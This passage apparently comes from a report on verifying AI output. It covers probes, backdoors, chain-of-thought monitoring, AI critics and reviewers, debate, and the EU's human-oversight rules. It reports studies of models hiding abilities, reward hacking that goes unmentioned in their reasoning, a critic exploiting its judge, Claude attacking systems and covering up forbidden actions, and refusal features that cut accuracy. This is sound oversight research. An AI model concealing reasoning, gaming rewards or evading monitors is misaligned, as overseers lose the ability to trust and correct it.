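A second method can help where a long enough record is impossible. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) consider whether astronomers should use machine learning to turn sparse radio data into pictures of black holes in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. Nobody can check these pictures against the black hole itself. They argue that astronomers can trust an opaque method, but only where other methods independently check its results. Where such checks exist, they see little need to make the method explainable. Teams can similarly check code by comparing its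 results with those of an older program that someone else wrote.

### What auditors gain from seeing inside

The tests described so far are black-box tests, in which testers see only a system's outputs. Auditors with white-box access can also study the model's parameters and its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. They can calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most, and use this to search for failures instead of waiting for them to occur. They can also change a copy of the model and see how its behavior changes. Mahran discusses published findings that adding random noise to a model's parameters can expose abilities it had been concealing, and that further training can restore abilities that seemed to be missing.

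Srivastava analyses a simple kind of white-box audit. The auditors have a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal state and guesses whether the current input is a trigger. Its quality, q, is the share of triggers it recognises plus the share of other inputs it correctly passes, minus 1. A probe that gets 90% of each right has a quality of 0.8, and one that guesses at random has a quality of 0. To estimate the average loss to within r, with a probability of at most p of missing that target, it is enough to have

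> (18 / (q²r²)) × ln(12/p)

inputs from real use and the same number of test inputs. For a probe with a quality of 0.8, a margin of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, this is about 62,000 of each. The number doesn't depend on how rare triggers are in testing.

This result is weaker evidence for the value of looking inside than it seems, because much of the white-box auditors' advantage comes from having inputs from real use, which the black-box testers didn't have. Black-box testers with the same inputs could run the system on them and average the losses. If they can tell good outputs from bad ones, about 740 inputs are enough for the same precision.

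A probe is more useful when people can't judge the outputs well, or when they want a warning before any harm occurs. But somebody has to know what to look for and have enough examples to measure the probe's accuracy. Mahran adds that if a probe can't distinguish two internal states, it can't show that either is absent.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours are computationally infeasible to detect, even for someone with the complete model and its training data. This limit matters most to a buyer who has reason to distrust the supplier.

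Most customers don't have white-box access, because the developers of many leading models keep the parameters private. Customers can ask whether independent auditors have had that access and what the auditors looked for, and they can always examine a random sample of the work the system has done for them.

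## Do explanations, visible reasoning or a view of the internals help people check?

Someone checking a sample of an AI system's work can often see more than the outputs. Most language models will explain an answer on request, some products show reasoning that the model wrote before answering, and researchers with access to a model's internals can study its activity. This extra information could help a reviewer catch wrong outputs, but it could also make the reviewer more confident in every output, including the wrong ones.

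### Explanations that win people over

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its predictions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in each experiment was more accurate than the people it was helping, so anything that made people agree with it more often would raise their accuracy. In one experiment, people sorting genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done better by copying it.

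Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether 50 reviews, of either beers or books, were positive or negative, and the AI judged 84% of them correctly. The third used 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, and the AI answered 65% correctly. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. The explanations for the reviews were highlights of the passages that supported the AI's answer, and those for the logic questions were short arguments written by a person.

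Bansal and colleagues tested people on beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions. Seeing the AI's answer and confidence made people more accurate in all three tasks, but adding an explanation made no detectable difference. Average accuracy on the beer reviews was 82% for people working alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% with an explanation as well. On the beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, it helped somewhat even when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on the book reviews and learned to rely on it less.

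The researchers also had the AI argue for both of its top two answers whenever it was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they still had to work out which answer was right, and their final accuracy didn't improve significantly.

### When an explanation is cheaper to check than the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that an explanation reduces overreliance when checking the AI's answer with it takes much less effort than doing the task alone. In the paper's account, so many explanations failed to help because they didn't save enough effort. For example, to check whether highlighted words in a review support the AI's answer, a person more or less has to read the review, which was the original task.

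They tested this with 731 people in five experiments on mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was real, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80% of the time. Its explanation was the path it had supposedly taken. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. The researchers measured how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers:

| What the researchers changed | Acceptance of wrong answers |
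|---|---|
| Highlighted the path in small and medium mazes | No detectable change |
| Highlighted the path in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) | Fell |
| Wrote the path out in words ("left, up, right…") | About the same as with no explanation |
| Turned the highlighted path blue after it crossed a wall | 0%, among 15 people |
| Paid 50 cents for each correct maze instead of 1 cent | Fell |

The written directions gave the same path as the highlighting, but following them square by square took so much work that they didn't help. The effect of the bonus suggests that people were at least partly choosing how much effort to put in.

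A path through a maze is a certificate, like the two factors of 8,051, because anyone can check it against the walls without knowing how the AI found it. A language model's explanation often isn't a certificate, because the model can support a wrong answer with statements that are all true and leave out the one that matters. The example of the blue path also overstates what explanations can do, because software that can detect where the path crosses a wall could reject the answer without asking anyone.

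An explanation can affect whether a review is worthwhile by changing how long it takes and how many faults it catches. In the earlier example, where 1% of functions were faulty, a review saved 4.8 minutes on average. That wasn't worth 20 minutes of reviewing, but it would be worth three if a good explanation made the review that quick. If the explanation also reassured reviewers so much that they caught only 40% of faults instead of 80%, the review would save 2.4 minutes, less than the three minutes it took.

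The 2026 experiments with language models described earlier fit this account fairly well. English comments didn't help Kaufman and Murali's participants, and gave them more to read without making the assertions easier to check. Citations are easier to check than a medical argument, and the physicians who received them in Chanda and colleagues' experiment became more accurate. But they received the citations together with the AI's answer, so we don't know how much the citations added.

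A paragraph about how leap years work would be a poor explanation of the month function, because every sentence in it could be correct even if the code left out the century rule. A short table of the function's output for February 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024 would be much better, because a reviewer could compare it with a calendar in seconds and see that 1900 is wrong. The reviewer should produce the table by running the code, since a table written by the model could also be wrong.

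### What written reasoning can leave out

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and this text becomes part of the input for the answer. It is therefore better evidence of how the model reached the answer than an explanation it writes afterwards. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this reasoning be monitored for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warn that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

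A model's written reasoning can be incomplete because the model does a great deal of computation that it doesn't write down. Researchers test for this by adding something to a question that might sway the answer, then checking whether the model mentions it in its reasoning. Suppose a model correctly says that February 2100 has 28 days. The researchers ask again, adding that a colleague got 29. If the model now says 29 and explains only that 2100 is divisible by four, its reasoning has left out what changed the answer. A single answer could change by chance, so researchers repeat the test on many questions.

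*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes several tests in which a monitor reads a model's reasoning without seeing the final answer. In one, the monitor has to detect that the model received a hint. In another, the model lacks information it needs, and the monitor has to predict whether the model will admit this or claim to have finished the job. That prediction is close to what a reviewer of code or research wants to know.

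A model that has to write down its steps may still leave out its reasons. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between what steps a model took and why it gave a certain answer. For example, a model might need to write out every step of a long calculation to get a gym member's balance, but not mention that it ignored refunds because the tests didn't include any.

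Even complete reasoning helps only if somebody notices the problem in it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, the last being that the monitor catches the harm. If each condition held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 77% of the time.

Many reviewers can't see the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which checked companies' documentation in May, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models give users summaries and that some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default. A summary is shorter, but it may leave out part of the reasoning.

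Full reasoning is often too long for a quick check. At 250 words per minute, 30,000 words of reasoning take two hours to read, far longer than running a test on February 2100. This is one reason developers commonly have another language model read it. The tests above don't show whether people would catch more wrong outputs if they read the reasoning themselves.

### Why written reasoning is becoming less informative

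In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offered some reassurance, because models that can't easily control what they write in their reasoning can't easily hide things from someone reading it. The outlook was worse by December, when *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of models that companies had not yet released. In these tests, many of the properties that make models easier to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

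One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites the report's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests managed problems of about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and they may not carry over to code or research. But if a model can do that much without written steps, readers can't infer much from short or missing reasoning about how much thinking went into an answer.

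Recent models were also better at leaving out specific content when researchers told them to, but they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models do this without instructions. This ability matters more for deliberate misbehaviour than for ordinary mistakes, because an error caused by not having learned the century rule involves no concealment.

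Anthropic and OpenAI have seen similar changes in their own models. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what makes a model's written reasoning easier or harder to monitor. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could also do more reasoning without writing it down, and some design changes also increased this ability. Later training with rewards or on text written by other models could give models more control over their written reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models become more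 intelligent.

Developers can make visible reasoning less useful for checking by rewarding reasoning that looks good. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run in which the reward depended partly on the visible reasoning. Signs of reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task) rose by 26% over the run, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward didn't depend on the reasoning, hacks were mentioned about as often at the end as at the start. Wen and colleagues found a similar effect with human ratings, where training for approval made errors harder to see.

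The trend may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The paper measures this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers. Reasoning that always reveals the answer scores 0.69, reasoning that lets a reader predict it nine times out of ten scores about 0.37, and irrelevant reasoning scores 0. The training improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable.

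Reasoning could get a perfect score on this measure and still be wrong. A reader who sees "The year is divisible by four, so February has 29 days" can predict the model's answer for 2100. They will spot the mistake if they know that 2100 is not a leap year, but otherwise they may find the reasoning convincing.

### How a probe reads a model's internal state

Because models can do so much without writing it down, researchers increasingly want to look at the computation itself. One way is to use a probe on the model's activations, which form a long list of numbers at each stage of processing a word. To build a probe that detects invented citations, researchers could:

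1. Have a model write a few thousand citations, and look each one up to see whether it exists.
2. Record the activations from the moment the model wrote each citation.
3. Let a computer choose a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for invented citations and low for real ones.
4. Test the weights on citations that played no part in choosing them.

If the probe does well in the last step, the activations contain information that distinguishes real citations from invented ones, at least in this collection. This doesn't show that the model "knows" it is inventing something. If most of the invented citations were about law and most of the real ones about medicine, the probe might only be detecting the subject. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that researchers need to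 be careful what they conclude from the presence of information in a network.

A probe could still be very useful for deciding what to review. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and a probe flags 90% of the faulty ones and 10% of the others. It flags 108 outputs, of which 9 are faulty and 99 are good. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them takes 36 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 1,000. The higher rate of faults among flagged outputs, about 8% compared with 1% overall, might also help reviewers stay alert. But people might treat the other 892 as correct, when one of them is faulty.

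### How researchers find features

A probe looks only for what its builders chose in advance. Other methods try to find out what a model represents without deciding beforehand. This is difficult because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder deals with this by rewriting each list of activations as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

> activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

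Each d is a fixed pattern, or feature, and each f is a number for how strongly that feature is active. Training adjusts the dictionary to reproduce the activations closely while keeping most of the f's at zero. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is most active and name it, for example, "refusal". The name is a guess until they strengthen or suppress the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

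Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, older model. The model correctly answered all 129 questions, each of which had two possible answers. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to harm-detection features, which interacted with a refusal feature and made the model draw less information from the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

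The internal evidence supports an explanation other than ignorance, which someone who saw only a wrong answer could have assumed was the cause. The intervention makes that explanation much more convincing than a plausible story would be. But the researchers already knew the correct answers and needed them to measure the drop. They also present the work as preliminary, and 7% of the answers were still wrong after the suppression.

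Newer tools are meant to make internal states easier to read. The Jacobian lens identifies concepts that a model represents partway through its computation by averaging how changes at that stage would affect later stages. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) explains that some positions in a text add a lot of noise to this average, and introduces a version of the lens that filters out much of it. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its activations into ordinary text. But the translation is itself written by an AI, so someone has to establish that it is faithful and not merely plausible.

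Barez and colleagues describe a gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how models do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow. They discuss features that never become active, features that duplicate one another, and features that change when researchers repeat the same training from a different random start. The last is a particular problem for reviewers, because two equally careful analyses of the same output might describe it in different terms. Barez and colleagues also list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk of this research, and say it isn't clear whether current methods are good enough for the most serious failures.

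Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on uses that could help within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's examples include catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning, and finding out why Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions it wasn't allowed to take. People investigating such an attack or cover-up already know that something went wrong and want the cause, whereas a reviewer of a new pull request doesn't yet know whether anything is wrong.

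The interpretability experiments described here tested whether the tools could reveal or change something in the model. None measured whether reviewers catch more wrong outputs when they have a probe or a list of features. Researchers could test this fairly easily by repeating the experiment with silent defects, giving some participants a probe's warnings and others random warnings, and comparing how many defects each group fixes and how confident they are.

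### Would full transparency settle the matter?

Even if researchers learn to read a model's computation completely, it can still be too long for a person to review. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and does about two operations with each of them for every word fragment it writes. If the month function is 60 fragments long, writing it takes about 12 trillion operations. At one per second, a person would need about 380,000 years to go through them. If a tool summarised every million operations in one clear sentence, reading the sentences at the same speed would still take more than four months without sleep. People in the maze experiment gave up on written directions that were far shorter than these summaries.

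Even if a tool could condense all this to a readable page, the reviewer would have to trust the tool's choice of what to leave out, and would still have to check whether the function is correct.

Suppose the page accurately states that the model treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The function returns 29 days for February in both 2000 and 2100. The first answer is right because 2000 is divisible by 400, but the second is wrong. Since the same mechanism produces both answers, the reviewer needs a calendar to tell which is correct, and anyone with a calendar could have checked both without the page.

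The reviewer would still learn from the page that the system will get 2100 wrong, which a correct answer for 2000 doesn't reveal. Knowing how a system works can therefore be much more useful for predicting its next output than for checking the current one. It can also help when an output can't be checked well at the time, as with strategic advice. If the internals showed that a model recommended entering a market because the user seemed to want to, and that the sales data made no difference, the user would no longer have much reason to believe the recommendation, even though it might turn out to be right.

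## Can other AI systems do part of the checking?

Another language model can find the fault in the month function, as can a person with a calendar. In the simplest arrangement, one model writes the code or text, a second model (often called a critic) looks for faults in it, and a person reads the work and the critic's report and decides. The critic can read every change, which people often no longer have time to do, but it misses some faults and reports others that aren't there.

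### A model trained to find bugs

OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that it trained to criticise code. The company paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The researchers therefore knew of at least one fault in each program and could tell whether a critique had found it.

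CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. When the mistakes were ChatGPT's own, raters preferred the model-written critiques to the human ones in 63% of cases.

The critic also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Contractors who started from the critic's comments caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms.

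OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered its rating. Second raters without a critique lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Still, at that rate, the flagged answers are a good place for a busy reviewer to start.

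### How many bugs current reviewers find

CriticGPT mostly reviewed short, self-contained programs, whereas today's AI reviewers can search a whole codebase and run its code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested these newer reviewers on 1,000 old pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each contained a bug that people had since confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and the other half were discovered afterwards. The AI agents reviewed the original changes without being told that they contained bugs.

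The best agent, which ran Claude Opus 5, used one of its first five comments to identify the bug 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost about $3.

Agents did worse on large changes, on changes that mixed several kinds of files, and on bugs that weren't visible in the diff. When they missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. The six strongest models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They also read far more than they tested, running code in only about 8% of their steps. In a task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request description both stated what the condition was meant to do.

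Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two private codebases at a large company. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private codebases were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. This difference explains about a fifth of the drop in performance.

Every task in this benchmark contains a bug, so it doesn't measure how often the agents would reject good code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested reviewers on both good and bad code. They asked three Claude 5.5 models to accept or reject 90 AI-written patches (small code changes) for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard set of tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed a stricter set.

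Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. No other combination of model and effort accepted a smaller share. False alarms were much less common, occurring in 27 of 315 reviews of correct patches (about 9%).

These false acceptance rates may overstate the reviewers' errors. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test may require something that wasn't in the original bug report, so a reviewer was arguably right to accept them.

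### A strict reviewer rejects good work too

An AI reviewer can also err in the other direction. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) describes AI agents that analyse X-ray observations and write the software they need. Every new tool must pass automatic checks and then a review by a model from a different company.

To test this, Zhou took copies of the software and planted 65 defects, such as invented values, reversed signs and tests that could never fail. The automatic checks stopped 18 of them. The AI reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, rejected 46 of the remaining 47. It also rejected 40 of 69 changes that had no planted defect.

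Suppose this reviewer checks 1,000 changes, 100 of which are defective. At those rates, it rejects 98 of the defective changes and 522 of the 900 good ones. Someone has to deal with all 620 rejections, 84% of which are false alarms.

The term "false alarm" is slightly unfair, because most of the objections were about real weaknesses, usually in the tests that came with the change. A team that wants thorough tests might welcome those objections. The catch rate may also be slightly inflated, since 11 of the planted defects copied errors that the AI reviewer had objected to in earlier work.

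Zhou compared eight models in the same role. They caught 31 to 46 of the 47 defects and rejected 0 to 40 of the 69 clean changes. The three GPT models caught the most defects and rejected the most clean changes. They also sometimes changed their verdict when they reviewed the same submission again. A catch rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how useful an AI reviewer will be.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

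Zietsman (2026) tested what AI reviewers can find without a specification, using short Python functions with one planted bug each. Claude reviewed each function five times. The first five functions had textbook bugs, such as a leap-year function without the century rule, and Claude caught all of them every time. A programmer who asked an AI reviewer to check the month function would probably learn that it gives the wrong number of days for February 2100.

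The next five functions broke conventions of particular industries. Claude caught three of these bugs in every review and a fourth in four of the five reviews. It never caught the fifth, which was in a function that estimated interest rates between two known points along a straight line, when the market convention is to work with their logarithms. The code was tidy and its arithmetic was sound. In all five reviews, Claude raised a concern about sorting but declared the function correct.

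Zietsman then gave five more functions to four AI tools, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. One function checked the order of diagnosis codes in medical records, but didn't enforce the rule that a code for an external cause can't be the main diagnosis. The four tools missed this in all 20 of their reviews. Another function had swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught the swap every time, while Claude's reviews all described the swapped values as the official ones.

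These experiments are very small and use bugs chosen to be hard, so we can't infer much about ordinary code from the percentages. But the pattern makes sense, because a human or AI reviewer can notice a broken rule only if it has learned the rule or can read it somewhere. If a gym's refund policy exists only in the manager's head, a second AI model has no more access to it than the first. Writing the policy down helps both. Zietsman found this out by accident when the functions' descriptions at first stated the industry conventions, so the reviewer could compare the code with the descriptions.

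Tests based on the conventions caught every bug in all three experiments. Whoever wrote the tests knew where the bugs were, which made catching them easier than it would be in practice.

### What people do with an AI's review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested whether experienced developers fill the gaps in an AI's review. The 29 developers, who had an average of 11 years' programming experience, carried out 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. They had no help in a third of the reviews, started from a review by GPT-4 in another third, and in the rest started from a review that listed every planted problem and that the researchers presented as AI-written.

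Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems, whether they worked alone or started from GPT-4's review. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the problems on average, so the developers added very little. They kept most of GPT-4's comments and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. In 24 reviews of each kind, developers commented on 484 different lines when working alone and 371 with GPT-4's help. The AI-assisted reviews contained more comments overall, but the extra ones were mostly about minor issues.

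Starting from an AI review didn't save developers time or make them more confident. Even the complete list of problems saved no time, because they still had to check each comment against the code.

Developers with the complete list did report nearly all the planted problems, so a better AI review leads to a better final review. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a 2026 model would probably raise the total. But if people still look mainly at what the AI flags, the faults it misses will get less human attention than before. Tufano and colleagues suggest that reviewers write their own comments before seeing the AI's. This takes more time but keeps the two reviews separate.

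### Reviewing scientific papers

AI reviewers are also starting to assess research. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the others from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

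| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that met all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. The comparison isn't quite even, because the models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit and may have included more small points.

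About a quarter of the AI criticisms were about something no human reviewer had mentioned, and roughly four-fifths of those were correct. Most of the mistakes came from gaps in knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of material spread over several long files, and treating minor issues as serious. These models are about a year old, so newer ones may do better. An editor who doesn't know the subfield would still struggle to identify the one criticism in six or seven that is wrong.

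The models also tended to repeat one another. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two different AI models and found that about 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Journals often choose reviewers with different expertise, which probably explains some of the difference. Still, the same objection from three AI models doesn't amount to three independent opinions.

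### When two reviewers miss the same fault

Two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults will together miss 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they always miss the same ones. Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If p is the share that each reviewer misses and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

> p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5, that is 12%, three times as many as if the reviewers were independent.

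The benchmark by Yang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often people and AI miss the same bugs. Claude Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of the bugs they had missed, so bugs that were harder for people tended to be harder for the AI too. Human reviewers had missed half of the bugs in the benchmark, which means that 17.9% were missed by both. If their misses had been independent, the figure would have been about 14%. The overlap is modest, and a person and an AI reviewing separately missed far fewer bugs between them than either did alone.

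Adding more AI reviewers helped much less. One review by GPT-5.6 Sol missed 34.4% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge. If three such reviews missed bugs independently, only about 4% of the bugs would escape all three. But when an agent combined three separate reviews by the same model, the combined review still missed 32.0%, and one that combined reviews by three different models missed 33.2%. Shared blind spots may not explain the whole shortfall, because the agent that merged the reviews could have thrown out some correct comments. Yang and colleagues gained more by asking one model for a more comprehensive list of problems than by combining reviews.

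Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they can lack the same knowledge, as with the rule about diagnosis codes. Using a different company's model can still help, as it did with the aircraft fuel.

### Letting two models argue

AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, avoids relying on a critic that agrees with everything by having two equally capable models argue for opposite answers. A person or a weaker model then decides which answer is right. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. For example, a model arguing that the month function is correct has to defend it for every year, while its opponent only has to point out that it gets February 2100 wrong.

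Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong. The early results were mixed. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates about a reading passage didn't make human judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) notes that debate had this advantage with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues later got good results with AI debaters, again with a hidden text. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so some of that advantage probably comes from the debaters finding the relevant passages.

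*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments with 507 people and no hidden text. Each question had two possible answers and concerned a little-known technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the subject. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single adviser, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

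Debate corrected many people's answers, but they were still right only 58% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. Combining several people's answers, with more weight for those who were more confident, raised accuracy to 65.3%. The method is encouraging, but it is still wrong about a third of the time, which makes it a rather poor safeguard.

Results for weaker AI judges were less consistent. In one set of tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, one model solved programming or logic problems, another criticised the solution, and a weaker one judged it. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, cutting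 false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule. People can also make the mistake of accepting an objection on trust that they could have checked.

A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. The models may not need to argue opposing sides, either. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a more cooperative way of settling disagreements between two models beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions with AI judges.

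Debate may be more useful in training. Wen and colleagues showed that rewarding a model for winning approval can make its errors more convincing. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar problem when a weaker AI judge rewarded a model's solutions to mathematics problems. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When they also trained a critic to argue against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

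This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critic, which was meant to prevent exploitation of the judge, learned to exploit the judge's preference for long answers. Its responses grew much longer, and it won almost every argument.

### Who checks the checker?

An AI reviewer is as opaque as the model it reviews. If people can't tell whether the first model is right, they have no obvious reason to believe the second, and adding a third to check the second raises the same problem. The chain of checks has to end with something people can confirm without trusting any of the models.

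People can often check an AI critic's objection without knowing how the critic found the fault. If a critic reports that the month function returns 29 for February 2100, anyone can run the function and compare the result with a calendar. In one of the tasks set by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 tested part of a video downloader on archived web pages and reported that it worked on only two of nine. A developer who doubts this can repeat the test.

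When an AI reviewer reports no problems, it offers no such evidence. To know how far to trust that report, people need to know how often the reviewer says the same about faulty work. They can measure this by planting faults, as Zhou did. Because they know where the faults are, the result doesn't depend on another model's opinion, but it describes only past performance and applies only to faults like the planted ones. An AI reviewer's objections are therefore more useful to a person than its approval, provided they come with an example the person can try.

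A model can sometimes break a claim that is too big to test all at once into steps small enough for a person to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses this kind of exchange. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are at most 10% and 5%, a false claim survives one check at most 15% of the time, and three independent checks at most about 0.3% of the time. But the checks aren't independent if the person brings the same mistaken belief to all three, such as that every fourth year is a leap year, because they can then all go wrong in the same way.

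## What makes human approval a real check rather than a formality?

Many organisations require a person to approve an AI system's work, no matter how many automated reviewers have already checked it. Policymakers call this human oversight, meaning that a person can understand, question, correct or stop what an AI system does. Approval is a real check only if the person is much less likely to give it when the output is wrong. A reviewer who approves 98% of correct functions and 98% of faulty ones delays the work without providing any information about which functions are correct.

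### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Most teams that approve AI-written code fall outside it. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

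- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border control, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

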